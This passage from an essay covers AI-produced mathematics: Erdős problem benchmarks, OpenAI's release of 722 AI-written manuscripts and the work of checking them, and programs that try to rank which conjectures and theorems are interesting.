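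Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. Bloom judged the problems himself rather than simply following the prizes Erdős had offered. Many of his choices never had a prize, and he left out some open problems with large ones.

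Epoch let each of five models try every problem once, with a limit of $300 and three days per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts.

One of the five was problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks how small the largest number in a set can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Doubling works, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that such savings are limited, so that for some constant c > 0 the maximum N of a set with n members always satisfies

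N ≥ c · 2^n.

Astra disproved this. However small a constant one picks, some set of this kind has a maximum below that constant times 2^n.

The September figures were soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them through OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs.

### Significance tiers and the checking filter

Epoch's other collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, goes beyond Erdős. Working mathematicians propose problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik reviews how notable a solution would be. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers, and the announcement of the pilot gave an example of each:

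| Tier | Who would care about a solution | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | People working on related questions, though no large research program gives it priority | A construction that improves a bound in graph theory |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area, as a typical piece of good work | A family of algebraic surfaces with ever more singular points |
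| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory | A polynomial whose symmetries form a particular group, M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area | A method to tell whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the collection as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". The board grades each problem before anyone solves it, so a company can't decide afterwards that whatever its model proved was important. The grades can still be wrong. In March 2026, Epoch removed a problem that an AI had already solved, after concluding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

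Epoch also requires that a computer program be able to check a proposed solution without anyone reading a proof. The M23 problem qualifies because a computer can quickly test a given polynomial, although finding one is very hard. Most open problems don't qualify, since they ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch acknowledges that this requirement favors concrete constructions, as well as the fields of combinatorics and number theory, and may exclude work that builds new theory.

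The condition can also exclude problems of the highest grade. The knot problem was the pilot's example of a breakthrough, but Epoch AI dropped it in July 2026 because the checking program would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough, according to the *FrontierMath* change log. Epoch also leaves out requests for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, since nobody would learn anything from an AI's failure to find one. The unit distance conjecture was widely believed, so this rule would have excluded a request for the counterexample that so impressed Gowers.

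Formal proofs relax the filter considerably. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so they can include general statements and don't have to guess which way the answer will go. They still need the definitions to be in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, or to be short enough to add. Fields that have barely been formalized are therefore at a disadvantage, however important their questions are.

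These filters affect research because companies like targets they can score. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that AI laboratories took an interest in Bloom's site when they realized that a single repository "could effectively be a benchmark". Bloom had compiled the site to help mathematicians, and for some time he criticized its use as a measure of AI progress because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance.

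### How far one person's questions can go

According to step 3 of the objection, people can supply knowledge of what to prove only at a limited rate. Erdős posed questions at a human rate too, but they lasted, and many groups could use them at once. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Epoch and some hobbyists drew on the list within about a year. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which surveys papers that claim AI solutions to open problems, finds substantial overlap between those problems and Bloom's collection.

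The number of open problems on the list has also fallen less than a reader of the headlines would expect. At the end of October 2025, 685 of its 1,105 problems were open. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 645 open or unresolved problems out of 1,221, using a database snapshot from 17 October 2026. The number marked as solved rose by 156, but Bloom's list grew by 116 in the same period, so the open total fell by only 40. The true number of open problems may be somewhat lower, because people can take a while to review a solution and update a problem's status.

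Problems remained on the list because the models failed at most of them, not because attempts were too expensive. At Epoch's budget of $300 per problem, one attempt at each of the 645 would cost less than $200,000. For this period, at least, good questions were easier to find than the ability to answer them, the reverse of what Bob described at MIRI. Erdős also chose his questions long before these models existed, so no hostile AI could have influenced the choice, which is the condition Alice needed for her oracle.

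People supplied the questions and also helped work on many of them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The extract in *From Solvers to Research* lists about twice as many collaborations with significant human involvement as results that an AI produced more or less alone and that had no comparable earlier literature.

Several things limit how far the Erdős example generalizes. The list is finite, and the best part of it is shrinking fast, with 17 of Bloom's 68 selected problems resolved within three months. The library that DeepMind's agent drew on, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), also takes problems from Green's list, a notebook of unsolved questions in group theory, and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Some of these sources are much less selective than Erdős was. DeepMind's agent proved 44 of 492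 conjectures from the encyclopedia, but Adamczewski and Bloom consider the significance of those conjectures uncertain.

Erdős's questions also come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do well. His list doesn't help someone decide which properties of a hospital's software to prove. Even in other parts of mathematics, DeepMind relied on people to find suitable targets. Aarhus University describes how one of its mathematicians, Gergely Bérczi, identified problems for the agent and validated its solutions.

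The collection also mixes deep questions with near-trivial ones, and a prover working straight through it will tend to solve the easy ones first. It took someone like Bloom, who had spent years on the subject, to tell them apart. He chose 68 problems, about a tenth of those that were open, and this gave every laboratory better targets. But this only works while such people stay involved, and Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can do it.

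It is unclear who will write the next list. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Litt has said that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Such a lemma isn't on any list, because the mathematician who needs it hasn't yet worked out what it should say.

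## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: results that arrive faster than people can judge them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased AI model, on subjects from number theory and geometry to theoretical computer science. Outsiders don't know who chose all the questions the manuscripts answer, whereas Erdős asked his publicly and people can usually look up where.

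### What OpenAI released

OpenAI announced the manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and put them on GitHub. They form 372 "result families", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result together with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs, so the number of separate problems is much closer to 372 than to 722.

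The results came from a test in which OpenAI gave this model about 4,000 research problems, because its models had reached the top of the company's existing mathematics benchmarks. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Employees then selected the results they considered especially significant, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026).

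People at OpenAI judged the results after the model had produced them, but it is less clear who came up with the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they suspected that the model had posed them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

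If they are right, part of the release already involves delegation, the side of the oracle dilemma that alarmed Bob. Nothing suggests that the model used the choice to steer anyone, but outsiders would struggle to check because OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve.

The success rate is also hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the failures. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because employees may have left out correct solutions they found dull, or lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, as he would expect in open science.

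The Indian Express reports that, by the repository's count, 300 of the main results, or about 42%, have formal proofs in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 127 solved problems. Part of the gap may come from counting manuscripts in one case and problems in the other. By either count, most results had no formal proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some results without a Lean proof may have issues, which it promises to fix.

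### Corrections and confirmations

The first withdrawals came a day later, on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research.

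Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Scientific American credits experts.

The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on a wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. He was not surprised that one error had spread to several papers. Papers can rely on each other's results, so the number of mistakes may be a poor guide to the number of wrong papers.

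Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that count covers only the faults people found in the first few days. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Confirmation has been slower and less clear. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release, says that its involvement does not validate the results and calls publication a first step toward human understanding of them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, however, said the group had confirmed the results. The Erdős problems offer a better outside check, because the release accounts for many of the solved problems in Bloom's selection, and he had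 judged those worth solving before he could have seen the answers.

### How much expert time the release would take

A rough calculation shows the size of the task. The times per paper are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to read one manuscript closely and decide whether it is right and what it is worth. For all 722, that makes

722 × 20 = 14,440 hours,

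or about eight years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. A first look of five minutes at each would take only about 60 hours.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, did something like this first look. He told New Scientist that he had gone through 30 manuscripts connected to his specialty, that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one was formally verified. If the same share of the whole release deserved a close reading, experts would have to read about 168 manuscripts:

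| Task | Manuscripts | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reading of everything | 722 | 20 hours | 14,440 hours, about 8 person-years |
| First look at everything | 722 | 5 minutes | 60 hours |
| Close reading of Buzzard's share | 168 | 20 hours | 3,360 hours, about 2 person-years |

One specialist's impression of 30 papers suggests that sorting the papers first could save most of the work, though it is a weak basis for an estimate about all of mathematics.

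Even eight person-years is not much for a whole profession. More than 8,000 people have signed an open letter criticizing how AI companies approach mathematics. If they divided the reading equally, each would spend less than two hours on it. But most of them couldn't judge most of the papers. A manuscript on operator algebras needs a reader who knows the field, and only a handful of people may be able to say whether its main idea is new.

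Those people are already behind. Terence Tao said the release settled about a dozen problems in his field and that he hasn't had time to read all the proofs, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

Twenty hours may also be too little, because many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and some are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University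 of Chile praised the papers he looked at for doing a better job of citing other people's work. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases, which would make each paper quicker to judge.

The pace matters more than the size of this one batch. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and released the manuscripts 39 days later. At that pace, OpenAI would release nearly 6,800 manuscripts in a year, and reading them all closely would take about 75 people working full time. The pace might not continue, since the model has already tried many of the best-known problems. But other companies could also produce such batches, and mathematicians are using AI in their own papers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

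### What a formal proof leaves for the reader

Formal proofs could remove a large part of this work. Referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of a conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify all of it. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic said its Claude model had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If companies can do this routinely, they can attach a Lean proof to every manuscript before anyone has to read it.

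Suppose 15 of the 20 hours go into checking the steps. If every manuscript had a Lean proof, the total would fall from 14,440 hours to 3,610. A reader would spend the remaining five hours on each manuscript confirming that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, then working out what the result adds and whether its method could be useful elsewhere. Lean can't do this part, and Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, points out that people can also prove "junk" theorems in it.

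One result in the release is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in school needs about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows each, so a billion for n = 1,000. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for methods with a smaller exponent. The record was about 2.37, and OpenAI's model claims 2.25. For n = 1,000 this would reduce the work by a further factor of

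1,000^(2.37 − 2.25) ≈ 2.3,

if everything else stayed equal. It usually doesn't, because methods with small exponents can carry so much extra work that they only pay off for enormous tables. Nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice, according to a summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

A Lean proof could establish that the exponent is correct, but the result's importance depends on who is judging it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared it to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a meter, while an engineer who wants a faster computer has no use for it yet.

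Some judgments about worth take far longer than five hours. In March 2026, Tao discussed the history of astronomy with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Copernicus's model, in which the planets move in circles around the sun, was a better idea than the old model with the earth at the center, even though its predictions were less accurate. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, credits its survival to judgment that people don't understand well enough to put into words, let alone turn into a signal for training an AI. If the same is true of some new mathematics, no one could write down in advance what a manuscript's reader should look for.

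Non-specialists can assess how a result's proof is guaranteed, but not the result itself. In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) discusses how the proofs were guaranteed, but says of the mathematics that "we have no standing to say anything".

### Whether more solutions are good for mathematics

Tao thinks solving problems has become the wrong target. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, titled *Math 2.0*, he argued that continuing to optimize blindly for problem-solving alone is "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people navigate a coast but are not their destination. Mathematicians who fail to solve a problem often develop methods and notice connections that prove more valuable than the solution. If a machine supplies the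 solution early, they may never do that work.

The open letter from 28 Fields Medal winners made a similar argument in September, warning that companies were using open problems to test their models and that this could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Bumiller writes in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao also worries about young mathematicians, who may lose years of work when a model solves their problem first.

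The follow-up work on the unit distance disproof is evidence against part of this. But several leading mathematicians had first rewritten the proof and explained why it mattered, which they can't do for hundreds of proofs at once.

The mathematician David Bessis thinks the hard part of mathematics comes earlier, in finding the concepts that make a theorem easy to state. For example, a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere between them. Students learn this theorem in a minute, but mathematicians used calculus for more than a century before they defined "continuous" precisely. A prover working through existing open problems starts from concepts that someone else found. It may invent new ones along the way, but people would have to read its proofs to notice them.

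Not everyone who welcomes the release denies this, and many are simply impressed by the results. By one ranking that Mowshowitz cites, the model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day marked the start of a new era. The economist Kevin Bryan went through the whole list within days and concluded that AI companies should do the same for medicine and batteries as fast as possible. For him, the proofs may matter mainly as a sign of what such models could do in fields where the answers are more directly useful.

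Mowshowitz also argues that the model must be good at checking its own work. He says many mathematicians would love to catch it in a mistake, and would have found a lot more by now if there were many. This is some evidence, but he wrote soon after the release, when few people could have read many 100-page papers, so errors could have gone unnoticed however much people wanted to find them.

The optimists' strongest evidence is that experts quickly recognized some of the results as important. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 1/2. The model produced a claimed proof that there are none whose real part is greater than 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows as the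 imaginary part grows. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the 7/8 bound would receive a Fields Medal at once.

He could say so without studying the proof because number theorists already knew what a result like this would imply, including much better estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. When people have wanted an answer for a long time, they have already done most of the work of judging its importance, and they only need to check that it is correct. For questions the model may have posed itself, someone has to work out from scratch whether the answers matter.

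### What authors owe their readers

The Association for Human Mathematics called OpenAI's release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Sundararajan objects that OpenAI leaves researchers to check, without pay, a large number of proofs that may not have been written for people to read. A model needs only some computing time to produce another manuscript, but anyone who reads it has less time for research.

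The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 had already addressed authors' duties to their readers. On 29 September the advisory group published recommendations asking AI companies to describe the model, the instructions they gave it and the computing time it used, and to provide formal proofs as far as possible. OpenAI followed part of this advice. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and the average computing time, but not the model's name or the time spent on each problem.

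A Lean proof doesn't fulfill all of these duties. All ten of the August results had one, but Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some experts still accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Readers also need to know which ideas are new and whose work they build on. Asking the author is usually the easiest way to find out, but when the author is a model that nobody outside the company can use, readers have to work it out themselves. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on the results, which would shift some of the burden back to the company.

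### Whether anyone has to judge every result

Step 3 of the objection was about how fast people can say what to prove. Tao's unread proofs and Lozano-Robledo's trouble with the abstracts support a slightly different claim, that people can take in answers only at a limited rate. OpenAI had about 4,000 questions, so finding them doesn't seem to have held it back. If people supplied nearly all of these, the release counts against step 3, at least while the stock of old problems lasts. If the model supplied many of them, OpenAI got around the human limit by delegating the choice of questions, as step 4 predicts.

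Nobody has to judge every result in pure mathematics, so the limit on how many answers people can take in matters less than it otherwise would. People already publish more theorems than anyone reads. A correct theorem can sit in a repository until a researcher needs it, and if it has a Lean proof, she can rely on it without checking it again. A search tool or an automatic ranking might help her find it. Valuable ideas could still go unnoticed for years, as Erdős's own solution to problem 333 did, but that would only delay their use.

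If results are left unjudged, other papers may build on wrong ones, as two of the withdrawn manuscripts did. A claimed solution can also put people off a problem before anyone knows whether the claim is right, and a student choosing a thesis topic can't wait several years to find out.

Postponing judgment is riskier outside mathematics. IThome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that Tao, in a talk at UCLA on 16 October, said he was more worried about power grids, air traffic control, drugs and chips. An AI's solution in these fields could be correct in the mathematical model and still miss what people needed, or exploit a gap in the model. Unlike an unread theorem about prime numbers, a hospital's waiting-list program affects patients from the day it starts running, so someone has to judge its specification before then.

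## Programs that rank conjectures, and how well they match mathematicians' choices

Since the late 1950s, computers have been able to produce mathematical statements much faster than people can read them. Hao Wang's Program II generated large numbers of statements in propositional logic, the study of how "and", "or" and "not" combine. According to *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024), the hard part was finding the few that were mathematically interesting. If a program could find them without any information about people, step 2 of the objection would be false for pure mathematics, and a domain-confined prover could choose its own conjectures.

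### Rules that programmers wrote by hand

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that started with 115 simple concepts, such as equality and set union, and 250 rules of thumb. AM kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and always carried out the task with the best reasons. When a task produced a new concept, other rules estimated how interesting it was. AM discarded the dull concepts and filed the mildly interesting ones under concepts it already had. It gave the very interesting ones their own full entries and could then explore them further.

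One of AM's rules is to examine the inputs that produce a function's extreme outputs, when those outputs can be ordered. AM applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors, with the lists ordered by length. The numbers with the shortest lists are essentially the primes. Under another rule, if a condition fails ten times as often as it holds, a weaker condition may be more interesting. AM found that very few pairs of sets are equal, so it weakened "equal" to "has the same length", which is a first step toward the natural numbers.

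AM also conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. It proved nothing, and by itself it found no mathematics that people didn't already know. Lenat explains that one can get rules like AM's by working backward from known discoveries, so it isn't very surprising that they led back to the primes. He also says that people can tell only in hindsight whether a new concept was worthwhile.

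AM was almost as productive when Lenat added some concepts from plane geometry, so its rules were not completely tied to one subject. But AM couldn't write new rules suited to the fields it uncovered, and the old ones became less useful as it moved away from set theory. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could modify its own rules. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

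Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s, mainly to understand what makes a good conjecture. The program deals with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. It generated inequalities such as I ≤ J or I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter stands for a number that describes a graph, such as the length of its shortest loop. It kept the inequalities that held for every graph in its database.

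Most of the survivors were dull, and more than half of the program consisted of rules for deleting them. DeLaVina, in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, describes several:

- If A ≤ B and B ≤ C are already on the list, Graffiti deletes A ≤ C, because it follows from them.
- If a conjecture about graphs without triangles also holds for all the graphs in the database, Graffiti deletes the narrower version.
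- Graffiti prefers conjectures that connect different kinds of quantity. It would rather compare the largest number of lines at a point with the length of a loop than with the smallest number of lines at a point.

Graffiti's conjectures inspired about eighty papers, including some by Erdős, so it had far more influence than AM. But Fajtlowicz himself chose which conjectures to announce. He looked through the output, gave the program counterexamples, and ran it again. He held back other conjectures because he couldn't estimate their value and didn't want to send out too many that were true but trivial. His deletion rules could remove certain kinds of dull conjectures, but he couldn't use them to identify which of the rest deserved a mathematician's time.

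The database was also a weak test of whether a conjecture was true, since Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session. Other researchers later checked about 200 of the conjectures against all graphs with ten or fewer points and found counterexamples to more than 40.

In the 1990s Graffiti adopted a stricter rule, the *Dalmatian heuristic*. It keeps a conjecture only if no known graph contradicts it and, for at least one graph, it gives a better bound than every stored conjecture. For example, if the stored conjectures give upper bounds on some quantity of 5 for graph G and 7 for graph H, Graffiti keeps a new conjecture that gives 6 and 6, because it improves the bound for H. It discards one that gives 6 and 8, because it improves neither bound. This rule kept the list short, but a conjecture can improve the bound for one graph without mattering to anyone.

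Simon Colton's program HR (2000) built new concepts from old ones by fixed production rules. Three rules, for example, lead from multiplication to the primes. The first turns "x times z equals y" into "x divides y", the second counts the divisors of y, and the third fixes that count at two. HR scored the concepts with hand-written measures. *Applicability* is the share of known cases that fit a concept, so "even" scores higher than "even and prime". *Comprehensibility* is higher for concepts that take fewer steps to build.

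In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five of HR's measures and tested how well each guided a search. They counted how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook the search found in a minute. Starting from basic arithmetic, a random search found 4.4 on average. Comprehensibility, the best of the five measures, found 8.6, while all five weighted equally found 5.9, so adding the weaker measures to the best one made the search worse. Comprehensibility gives a low score to concepts that take many steps to build. This keeps the search on simple concepts, which helps at the start but penalizes deep concepts later.

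### Theorems as compression

The hand-written rules reward features that their programmers associated with good mathematics. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes a more general reason to value a theorem. On this view, a good library of theorems is short but lets people prove many other statements in a few steps.

Let T be the theorems already in the library, t a new theorem, and M the set of all provable statements. The value of t depends on how well T together with t compresses M. In other words, it depends on how much of M someone can derive from the enlarged library in at most k steps, compared with the number of bits it takes to write the library down. For example, the identity

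a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b)

shortens every calculation that contains a difference of two squares. The statement 17² − 4² = 13 × 21 is just as true, but it helps only with those two numbers, so it costs bits and gives almost nothing back.

The length requirement prevents someone from joining a hundred theorems with "and" and passing them off as one very powerful theorem. The joined version would take about as many bits as the hundred separate ones, so the library would be no shorter.

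Bengio and Whitammer also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising. If a program thinks a statement is true with probability p, it can expect to learn

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits from finding out. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Surprise can't be enough by itself, though. Whether the trillionth digit of π is even is a perfect coin toss to anyone who hasn't calculated it, and no mathematician would build a career on the answer. The compression measure would rank this fact low, because almost nothing follows from it.

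Bengio and Whitammer want a training goal that defines a good theorem without human labels of interestingness, although they think a program would learn faster if it first studied theorems that people already value. Nobody can compute their measure directly, because M is far too large, so they suggest rough substitutes, such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem. They leave the value of theorems in applications to future work, but note that many theorems people pursued for their beauty later turned out to be useful.

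### FERMAT, which learns its own measure

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested HR's measures in FERMAT, an environment in which a program builds a mathematical theory one action at a time. The program has nine kinds of action for making new definitions from existing ones and four for making conjectures. A conjecture can be that one definition implies another, that two are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only certain listed objects satisfy it. The program can also use an automatic prover to try to prove or disprove a conjecture.

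After a few steps there are far too many possible actions to try them all, so the program needs a score for how promising each definition or conjecture is. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a computer to discover this scoring formula. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new scoring programs modeled on the best ones so far.
2. Each scoring program guides FERMAT through several one-minute runs.
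3. Its grade is the average number of items it finds from the textbook list.
4. The programs with the highest grades become the models for the next round.

They ran this with and without an extra step in which a language model picks out useful pieces of code for later rounds to reuse. The version with this step is called EvoAbstract. The table gives the average number of listed items each method found from three starting points. The list had 180 items for number theory and 67 for the finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

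| Scoring method | Start: zero and "add one" | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 formulas that GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Repeated improvement, no code reuse | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Repeated improvement with code reuse (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

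When starting from basic arithmetic, repeated improvement found more than twice as many items as the best hand-written measure. Reusing code made no clear difference. It helped slightly with one starting point and hurt with the other two, and results varied a lot between the four runs.

The best average, 24 items, is only 13% of the list. FERMAT reached divisibility, powers and the primes, but it had trouble finding the textbook's conjectures. The learned formulas also scored equality too highly, which produced many redundant or empty statements. By the time FERMAT discovered the primes in a run, it had usually accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes.

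FERMAT's programs were given no person's opinion of a concept, but the grades came from a textbook, whose authors had already decided what was worth teaching. The learned formula is therefore a faster way to reach concepts that people had already chosen. Using the same method in a new field would require a list of good answers for that field or another way to recognize them.

### The theorems that mathematicians single out

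Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared computed scores directly with mathematicians' choices. This is a preprint by a single author, dated November 2026, and the results need independent confirmation. Gangloff used Mathlib, which at that point contained about 237,000 theorems written by hand. Surveys of mathematicians tend to be small, so Gangloff looked for theorems that people had already singled out in the course of their work, and used three labels:

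- *Marked*: the documentation at the top of a file names the theorem as one of the file's main results. There are 3,205 of these.
- *Listed*: the theorem appears on one of four lists that people maintain alongside Mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- *Named*: a comment calls the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684 of these, though some of the "names" are only descriptions like "key technical lemma".

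The labels mostly apply to different theorems. For any two labels, 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one of them have both.

Gangloff then took 15 measurements of each theorem, all of which are available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, and how predictable its wording is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length compared with the statement, how long a chain of earlier results it rests on, and how many areas of mathematics it draws from. A simple statistical model gives each measurement a weight and adds them up:

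score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₅f₁₅

Each f is a percentile within the theorem's own area, so an area where all proofs are long gets no advantage. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files and tested them on others.

The results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each theorem that has the label is paired with each one that doesn't, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the labeled theorem has the higher score. With two labeled theorems and three unlabeled ones there are six pairs, so a ranking that gets five right has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. In Gangloff's main tests, both theorems in a pair come from the same area.

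| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof compared with statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later results use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 measurements | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 measurements plus that judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

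The full set of measurements did better than any one of them. A single measurement, such as the length of a proof relative to its statement, would fail because Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, while a routine calculation can need a long proof for a short statement.

These scores are good, but they would still leave people with a lot to read. Only about 14 in every 1,000 theorems are marked as main results. With an AUROC of 0.783, an average main result ranks below about 22% of the unmarked theorems in its area, which is more than 200 theorems in an area of 1,000. Such a ranking could help someone decide where to start in a collection like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but they couldn't safely use it to decide which ones to skip.

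### Why later use doesn't help

When Gangloff added a theorem's later usage to the 15 measurements, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003, well within the margin of error. Usage alone predicts the labels weakly, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.63, but the statement and the proof already contain that information. Usage also measures a different kind of value, since thousands of proofs might need a small lemma about rearranging a sum that no one would call a main result.

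This is a problem for the substitute that Bengio and Whitammer suggested for their compression measure. One of Gangloff's usage measurements estimates how much the library saves by stating a theorem once instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed. If u proofs use the theorem, its proof has length p and its statement has length s, then the saving is

(u − 1) · p − s.

A theorem with 10 uses, a proof of length 50 and a statement of length 8 gives a saving of 442. This saving didn't help to predict what mathematicians single out. The original idea may still be right, because it concerns all provable statements, while usage in Mathlib covers only the proofs people have written there.

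Mathlib's files also list their main definitions, and for these the pattern is reversed. Measurements available when someone writes a definition predicted this list with an AUROC of only 0.61, while later use reached 0.68. The form of a definition also barely predicted how much people would go on to use it. This fits David Bessis's view that finding the right concepts is the hard part of mathematics. A program may be able to recognize a promising theorem as soon as it has a proof, but it would have to try out a new definition for a while to learn whether the definition was any good.

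### What the language model knew

The judge in the table was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024. It rated each theorem from 0, for a routine technical lemma, to 9, for a famous landmark. Gangloff hid the theorem's name so that the model couldn't recognize it by name.

That comparison gives the measurements an advantage, because they use the proof and the judge was given only the statement. Gangloff therefore also gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems. On the marked and named theorems, the judge and the measurements then scored too closely to tell which was better. On the curated lists, the judge was clearly better, at 0.820 against 0.775.

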